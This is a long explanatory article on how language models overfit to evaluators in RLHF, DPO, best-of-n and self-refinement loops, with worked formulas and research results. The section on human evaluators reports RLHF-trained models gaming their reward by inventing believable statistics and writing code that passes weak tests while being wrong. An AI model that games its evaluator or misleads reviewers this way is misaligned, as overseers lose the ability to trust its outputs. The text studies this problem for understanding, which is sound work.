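# Overfitting to feedback when language-model text is revised or trained in loops

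## How feedback becomes a loss and how the loop closes

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and developers use feedback to improve what it writes. An evaluator scores the text, the text or the model is changed to raise the score, and the process repeats. The evaluator can be a person, a model trained to imitate people's choices, or a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the text. Because no evaluator is right about everything, the score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. This is overfitting to the evaluator, and researchers also call it overoptimisation or reward hacking.

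In an invented example, a model drafts a paragraph on why bread rises: "Bread rises because of yeast. The yeast makes gas and the dough gets bigger." A judge, which is a language model prompted to evaluate text, gives the draft 5 out of 10, with the comment that it should name the gas and explain what holds it in. The model revises: "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Gluten, a stretchy web of protein, traps the gas in bubbles, and the dough swells." This version gets 7, with a request for something more thorough and engaging. The next version opens with "a truly fascinating process", calls yeast "a remarkable living organism" and ends with "the airy loaf we all love". It gets 9. The second revision added adjectives where the first had added facts, and a baker would probably choose to print the version that scored 7.

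Only the draft changed in those two rounds. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it writes, stayed the same, so if someone asks again tomorrow, it will start with much the same flat sentence about yeast. When the model or another instance of it criticizes the draft, researchers call this draft loop self-refinement.

A developer can instead use two rounds of feedback to change the model's weights. The model writes two paragraphs for each of several thousand prompts, people mark the one they prefer in each pair, and training adjusts the weights to make text like the preferred paragraphs more likely. The changed model then writes new pairs, and the marking and training are repeated. If the people marking tend to prefer paragraphs containing "truly fascinating", the phrase now turns up in first drafts across users and subjects.

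The usual form of this weight loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model under training is called the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the repeated version as an algorithm in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In round k, the policy from round k−1 writes two answers to every prompt, and labellers mark the better one. The developer pools the new comparisons with the old ones, samples from both, or discards the old ones, then trains a reward model on the result to give any text a numerical score. The developer then chooses a starting policy (the latest, the original or a blend of them) and uses reinforcement learning to move it towards text that the reward model scores highly. The loop closes because each new reward model is trained on text from a policy that the previous reward model shaped. In the draft loop, the judge usually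 stays the same and only the revised text is fed back.

### From a preference to a number

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a reinforcement-learning problem without a given reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action simply appends that token to the text. Text has no rules that determine success the way the rules of Go determine the winner, so developers have to derive the reward from data, and how they do this determines what the loop optimises.

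A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did, and training consists of making it smaller. At each step the training program works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in every weight (this list of responses is the gradient) and nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it. The basic loss for a language model, in the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with small changes, is

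$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D for a collection of texts, and y for one text of T tokens. P_θ(y_t | y_<t) is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position t, given all the tokens before it. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over D, and the logarithms are natural. A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

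This loss trains the model to imitate good and bad text alike. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Training therefore needs a signal that marks some texts as better than others. People can provide that signal by comparing two answers, which they find easier than writing an ideal one.

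To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every text a latent score and ties the chance that a reader prefers one text over another to the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The prompt is x, the text that the reader chose is y_c, the one the reader rejected is y_r, and r_φ(x, y) is the score from a reward model with weights φ. The function σ squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for training the reward model is the average negative logarithm of that probability, over a dataset D of comparisons:

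$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the reward model scores the plain bread paragraph 2.0 and the gushing one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1.0) = 0.731 to a reader preferring the plain one. If the reader did prefer it, the loss on this pair is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the label favors the gushing one instead, because the reader likes adjectives or clicked the wrong box, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313. That label also pulls on the scores about 2.7 times as strongly, because the pull is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite label.

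The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, and a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The size of the difference also doesn't show how much better one text is. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that Bradley-Terry gives the probability of a preference, not its strength. If every reader prefers a corrected comma to the error and a true date to a false one, the formula treats the two improvements alike. Lambert reports that Llama 2's developers addressed this by subtracting a margin inside σ, based on how far apart the annotators had rated the two texts.

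If 73.1% of a large group of readers prefer the plain paragraph, the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.582 at a reward difference of 1.0. With a single label from one reader, the loss is 0.007 at a difference of 5.0 and keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes the reward model towards certainty about a pair that only one person has judged.

### Moving the policy

Once a reward model exists, the policy can train against it. Maximising the raw score would send the policy wherever the reward model happens to hand out high numbers, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

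$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with weights θ, gives to the whole text y in reply to the prompt x. π_ref is the same quantity for the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, and β sets the price of moving. Take a paragraph of 100 tokens, each of them 5% likelier under the policy than under the reference. The logarithm comes to about 4.9. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.49, and a score of 2.0 counts as 1.51. Wolf and colleagues set β at 0.0001 in their main runs, which makes the same penalty 0.0005, or next to nothing.

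Averaged over the policy's own output, that logarithm is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence), the standard measure of how far training has moved a model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{z} P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

P is the policy's distribution, Q is the reference model's, and the sum runs over every possible text z. If the reference model opens a paragraph in two ways with equal probability and the policy now uses one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a true distance, as Lambert notes, although people in the field talk of "KL distance". In the direction used above, it heavily penalises text that the reference model would almost never have written. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety,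 because without it the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The policy picks discrete tokens, so gradients cannot flow from a text's score back to the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning gets around this by sampling texts from the policy, scoring them with the reward model, and raising or lowering the probability of each text according to its score. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much the policy changes in one update.

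Best-of-n sampling uses the scores without training the policy. The model writes n candidates, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This selection still shifts the distribution of the text that reaches the reader. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the shift as a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. Each further unit of divergence takes more samples than the last, with a divergence of 0.64 for the best of 4, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

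Rafailov and colleagues went the other way and dropped the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can afford to compute Z(x), which is a sum over all possible texts, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both texts in a pair share a prompt, Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, and so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

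$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss again, with β times a log-ratio in place of each score. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both terms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.693. To bring the loss down to the 0.313 of the bread example, the two terms must differ by 1.0. With β at 0.1, that happens when the chosen text has become 148 times as likely as under the reference and the rejected text 1/148 as likely. Over 100 tokens, each of these changes averages about 5% per token.

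The gradient of this loss is largest on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without that weighting could make the model's text degenerate. The loss still depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected texts, so the chosen text can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. Lambert describes one remedy, which is to add a next-token loss on the chosen text. Even without a reward model, the evaluator's errors pass from the labels into the policy, and Lambert counts DPO and its relatives among the methods still prone to over-optimisation. DPO's equivalence with RLHF relies on the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats that equivalence as conditional.

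### When the feedback is a comment

The loop that revised the bread paragraph consisted of a rating, a remark about what was missing and a rewrite. It didn't compute any derivatives, but several research groups describe this kind of loop in the language of gradients. *TextGrad* (2024) is the best-known system of this type. *TextualVerifier* (2025) explains that when the parts of a system pass each other plain language, backpropagation (the procedure that carries a gradient back through a network) has nothing differentiable to run through, so a model's written criticism takes its place.

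*How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) writes the loss in words, as a function that returns one sentence if the prediction matches the right answer and another if it doesn't. Open-ended text has no right answer to match. In an example from *ToolGrad* (2025), a critic says that a summary misses the core concept and explains why. This criticism is the loss, and another model uses it to edit the prompt.

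The analogy with gradient descent is loose but usable. The negated rating serves as the loss, the comment gives a direction, and the rewrite is the step. A gradient is exact for its loss, and a small enough step against it lowers that loss. Feedback has no such guarantee, because a comment can be wrong about what would raise the judge's own rating, and the rewriting model can overdo the change or spoil a sentence that was fine. *Feedback Descent* (2025) acknowledges that such feedback is approximate and sometimes contradictory, and that gradient descent's convergence guarantees don't carry over. It argues that comments are useful because they contain more information than a number. Best-of-n uses only the scores, so it has to find improvements by chance, whereas a comment points to the weak sentence.

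TextGrad's instructions to the rewriting model say that the feedback "may be noisy" and leave the model to identify what is correct. Gradient descent updates weights without any such judgment. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested textual-gradient methods on prompts in a series of experiments and case studies in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. The methods often improved performance, but the gradient analogy did not accurately explain their behavior.

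A loop can overfit to feedback even when the feedback has no derivative. Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n, which involves no gradient in the policy. To overfit, a loop needs a standard of "better" and some way of favouring text that meets it. A judge's rating and comments supply the standard. The loop favours such text strictly if it keeps a revision only when the rating goes up, and less strictly if it keeps every revision and uses the comments to guide the changes.

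### Two things called overfitting

In ordinary machine learning, overfitting means that a model has memorised its sample. A reward model can do this because it is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and it can lower its loss by learning incidental details, such as one labeller's preference on one occasion for an answer with a semicolon. Accuracy then rises on the comparisons it trained on and falls on new ones of the same kind. According to Lambert, most developers try to avoid this by passing over the data only once, though Wolf and colleagues made five passes. Gao and colleagues compared four passes with one and found no change in the final result, while a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better.

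Overfitting to the evaluator happens one step later, in the policy, and can occur even if the reward model has perfect accuracy on fresh comparisons. The policy gets better at earning a high score from the reward model, but that score doesn't exactly match what people wanted. Lambert's examples, neither of which involves memorisation, are long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and strings of rare tokens that trigger a numerical quirk in the reward model.

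Wolf and colleagues explain the mechanism. A reward model learns from text that the starting policy wrote. Training then changes the policy until it writes kinds of text that were not in the reward model's training data, so the reward model's scores for that text are extrapolations. Because the policy is trained to increase its score, it will drift towards text that the reward model scores too highly.

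To detect overfitting to the evaluator, researchers use two separate scores. The loop optimises the proxy score, while the gold score comes from a more trusted evaluator that the loop does not optimise against. This evaluator can be a panel of people or, in cheaper experiments, a much larger reward model used in their place. Testing the reward model on comparisons it has not seen can reveal memorisation, but overfitting to the evaluator appears only as a gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues have measured how that gap grows as optimisation continues.

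Goodhart's law underlies both. Gao and colleagues quote its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They treat ordinary overfitting as a special case, in which the measure is the score on a finite sample and the real aim includes texts outside that sample. Lambert prefers to treat overfitting as a separate problem. The classification matters little, because anything the reward model memorises by accident becomes another error that the policy can learn to exploit.

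### How an evaluator goes wrong

A tired labeller gives the bread paragraph 6 today and 7 tomorrow. This error is random, with no consistent direction, so averaging more ratings shrinks it. It still does some harm to a loop that selects the highest-scoring texts, because their scores reflect luck as well as quality. Gao and colleagues analyze the case where a proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance and a mean of zero, a text with a proxy score of 2.0 has a gold score of 1.0 on average. Half the apparent gain is luck, so some effort is wasted, but the other half is real, and raising the proxy score further still raises the gold score rather than lowering it.

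Quality declines only when the evaluator's errors are systematic, meaning that they favor the same kind of text each time. Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate two ways this can happen. In the first, longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model learned to favor length and continues to do so at lengths where longer answers are no longer better. In the second, length never made the answers better, but informative answers tended to be long. The reward model learned to favor length, so a policy can earn the reward by padding its text without adding information. Asking the same evaluator again doesn't help, because it will repeat the mistake with the same confidence. A policy could also manipulate its evaluator on purpose. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from the GPT-3-class models they used, but they warned that their results might not hold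 for models capable of it.

Human labellers are biased too, and sometimes choose output that only looks like what they asked for. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Their own experiments leave out this source of error, because they define the gold reward model's scores as the truth.

The writer and the judge can also share an error. Suppose the same model writes and judges the bread paragraph, and it has learned that yeast gives off oxygen. The draft will contain that mistake and the judge won't flag it. If the judge alone has a bias towards adjectives, it takes some revision before the loop exploits that bias, but a shared mistake is in the first draft, loses no marks, and can't be removed by revising to the judge's comments. Using a different model as judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ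 from the writer's. Gao and colleagues list a related concern among their limitations, which is that reward models may be so similar to one another that a gold reward model is a poor stand-in for people.

### Three views of the loop

One view is that a policy will eventually overfit any fixed evaluator, because optimisation is a search that finds the evaluator's errors among other things. A second view accepts this but holds that the reward model can be retrained on new preferences about the latest policy's text, which cover exactly the region where its scores had been unreliable. Wolf and colleagues began their study unsure whether this resolves the problem, postpones it or only brings it back in another form. A third view is that a model can judge its own text well enough to train on its verdicts, because recognising a good paragraph takes less skill than writing one. People who hold these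 views disagree about whether random error averages out as feedback accumulates, and whether retraining removes an evaluator's biases or teaches them again, since the new data come from a policy the old evaluator shaped. They also disagree about whether a paragraph revised under a judge's comments keeps improving or is at its best when the judge scores it 7, before revision takes it to a 9, and about whether small distortions grow from one version of a model to the next. Finally, they disagree about how much this matters in practice, which depends on whether someone watching the right score can stop in time.

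## The view that any fixed evaluator is eventually overfitted

Some of the earliest evidence for this view comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used RLHF to train policies to summarize Reddit posts. With an ordinary amount of optimization, the method worked well. Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

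The team then tested how far they could optimise a policy against one reward model. They trained policies against an early version of it, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

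Summaries from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 are clearly badly written. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a girlfriend's ex followed much the same template, with someone "stubbornly" doing something, three question marks, a clause about "negatively effecting" something and a plea for help. This template emerged from optimizing the policy for a higher score. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, so the reward model had learned something real about summaries, and the policy kept that part while adding junk that also scored well.

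Automatic measures that aren't learned can fail in the same way as learned reward models. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, quality peaked sooner than with their reward models and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model that had only imitated people, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained on feedback. Agreement between the largest reward model and the labellers also dropped, from 69.7% to 62.3%. Some of that drop occurred because the better summaries were harder to tell apart, and the labellers' agreement with one another fell from 70.8% to 60.4%.

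Theory suggests that optimizing almost any proxy can lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy reward unhackable if, roughly, a policy can never raise it at the expense of the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes this definition as very restrictive because, outside trivial cases, the proxy has to rank policies in the same order as the true reward does. A reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons is very unlikely to meet that standard.

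### How the gain rises and falls

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure the whole curve, but this would have taken far too many human labels, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the one it scored higher in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a policy's answers against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score throughout.

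They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores so that a gain of 1.0 is one standard deviation. For the horizontal axis they used d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance: doubling a small change to the policy roughly quadruples it. Two formulas fitted the gold score R, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

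The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to text becoming unlike anything in the reward model's training comparisons.

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, chosen for easy arithmetic, the best-of-n formula becomes d − 0.2d². Its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5, where the gain peaks at 1.25. That distance corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. The gain then falls, returning to zero at d = 5.

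| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

More than half of the available gain comes from the first four candidates. The last row is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000 candidates, where the gain in this example is only 7% below its peak. However, they chose the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

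Best-of-n overfits slowly because each further unit of divergence requires so many samples. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, since each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Stiennon and colleagues' garbled summaries came at a d of about 16. Reaching that d by best-of-n would take about 10^109 candidates.

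The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at about 2.7 and reaches zero at about 7.4. Gao and colleagues don't trust the formula very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs much more of it for the same gain. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold peak.

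One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a gold score of −0.34. Scores for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

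### What size and data change

Larger reward models made b smaller, smoothly and fairly predictably, so the gold score peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

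In the best-of-n formula, any b above zero produces a peak, which is what people who hold this view mean by "eventually". But reaching the peak can take a very large number of candidates. If a better reward model halves b in the example to 0.1, the peak moves to d = 5, the gain there doubles to 2.5, and reaching it would take 200 billion candidates. Someone choosing among 100 drafts with that reward model has no practical reason to worry about passing the peak, though the proxy score will still overstate how good the chosen draft is.

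The same rise and fall appears in methods that have no explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the result is stronger evidence for a rise followed by a fall than for any particular formula.

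Aouad and colleagues took up the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In their model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, and p is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. They prove that the average gain Δ can't exceed a limit, whatever method the developer uses:

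$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from K follows from the fact that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K), which is linear in d and matches the rising part of the earlier curves. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data can't distinguish any other answer from an average one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so each additional answer the developer knows about adds less to the gain than the one before.

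They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score that best-of-n reached, while M itself accounted for 57.1%. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. With either logarithmic fit, returns on data diminish fast. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the square root of log M from 2.5 to 3.6.

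Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Under the older view, researchers had to find the safe distance by experiment for each reward model. The theorem only sets a ceiling on the gain, so it does not prove that quality eventually falls, as the view requires. A policy that reached the ceiling and stayed there would also satisfy the theorem. The evidence that quality falls comes from the experiments.

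### What gets overfitted in prose

Length is the best-measured bias. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their reward models preferred the edited versions. The largest policy-sized model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. This overall figure hides a bias towards length. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

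Their policies learned to write longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the advantage that training on feedback had over imitation. After the researchers controlled for length, people's preference for the policy's summaries over human-written ones fell by about five points, to around 65%, so most of the improvement was real. A longer summary can also be better because it has room for more of the post. Gao and colleagues mention a clearer failure from their other experiments, in which optimised policies gave very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

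*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. One plausible explanation is that a policy that can't increase its reward through length will exploit some other feature instead. Smaller models and models with tighter limits on KL divergence relied more on length.

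*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier studies in which other features of style led people to approve flawed answers. The features were assertiveness (Hosking and colleagues), flattery (Sharma and colleagues) and length (Kabir and colleagues). The paper also cites Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model against a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and got long answers of lower quality.

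Bulleted lists and emojis are easy for a policy to add and for a reward model to detect. Suppose that, between two answers with the same content, readers choose the one with a list 57% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.3. If the reference model uses a list in 30% of its answers and β is 0.1, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies the odds of a list by e³, or about 20. It then uses a list in 90% of its answers, a rate no reader asked for. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on models' answers, but it does not measure the size of this risk.

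### When people are the evaluator

Gao and colleagues treated their gold model as correct by definition, but people can be fooled. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguished whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and how it scores on the automatic reward used in training. They chose two tasks where correctness can be checked independently. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, and a full set of tests showed whether the program worked.

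For the questions, the researchers trained policies against two reward models, one built from people's ratings of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to approximate a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the output came from before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

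| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after RLHF, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The two right-hand columns cover only items that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. On the questions with the first reward model, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing at random between two options.

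The trained models learned to make errors harder to catch. On the questions, they defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. One model made up economic statistics and attributed them to named researchers, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of the numbers. The programs became less readable, and wrong ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, whereas a pre-RLHF program for the same problem passed 58.3% but typically failed the evaluator's first test.

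The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain these results. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

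The experiment does not quite show a policy overfitting to people directly. Nobody rated outputs during training, so the policies learned to exploit automatic stand-ins for people, and the exploits then worked on real people too. The stand-in for the programming task was deliberately weak. The time limits also matter, because a reader with an hour and access to other sources would catch some of the invented statistics. But those limits are generous compared with the minute or so that an anonymous visitor to a voting site might spend, and developers train on such votes.

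### A public leaderboard as the evaluator

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models, type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

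A company that does this is running best-of-n with the crowd as evaluator and whole models as the candidates. The winning version's high score is partly luck. If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. The rest of the winner's advantage is a real difference in how much voters liked it, which can come from better answers or from a style that suits voters. The score alone can't separate the two.

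Companies can also learn the crowd's tastes from the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of this data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the same site. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is a large gain, but it counts as overfitting only to the extent that the model's answers to other people's prompts did not also improve.

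Eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that the study grew out of their experience submitting models. Their first recommendation is that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. That would stop companies from hiding losing scores, but it would not stop anyone from training on the votes.

### Where the case stops

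Most of the curves behind this view rest on a simulated gold score, which can itself be wrong. In the riddle example, the proxy chose from 30,000 candidates a sentence explaining that a pothole lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave this 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment ranks the pothole as the better answer. Errors like this raise the average gold score, so a policy that learns to exploit them appears to be improving. People may therefore see a decline earlier than the simulated curves show. Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model, but they still list tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work.

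The two experiments that avoid a simulated gold score each have a limitation. Stiennon and colleagues measured a real fall in human preference, but on only one task and when optimizing against an early reward model that they later replaced. Wen and colleagues measured actual correctness, but it stayed almost flat instead of falling as approval rose.

All of these training experiments also keep the evaluator fixed, but developers can collect new comparisons and retrain it, as Stiennon and colleagues did during their project. The curves describe what happens between one collection and the next.

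## The view that fresh feedback corrects the evaluator

Developers usually collect new comparisons on text from the latest policy. According to the second view, this keeps overfitting in check because the policy now often writes the kind of text that its reward model overrates. Exploits that were hard to find when the policy rarely used them therefore become easy to find. People can compare samples that contain them, and the next reward model learns from their choices.

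Suppose the bread policy now opens most of its paragraphs with "truly fascinating". In many of the next thousand pairs, only one paragraph will have the phrase. If readers favour the one without it, the new reward model gives the phrase a lower score and the next policy drops it. This works only while the policy still writes some paragraphs without the phrase. If every paragraph has it, its effect on the reward cancels out of each comparison, and the labels can't show whether readers mind it.

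### Weekly updates

Stiennon and colleagues had already retrained their reward model during their project. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic made retraining routine while developing chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues had split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores early in training, but later the model not used for optimisation gave it lower scores than the other did. Bai and colleagues attributed this gap to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers.

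To fill the gap, they had crowdworkers chat with their best current policy and choose between two answers at each turn. They added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and gave that policy to the crowdworkers. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons.

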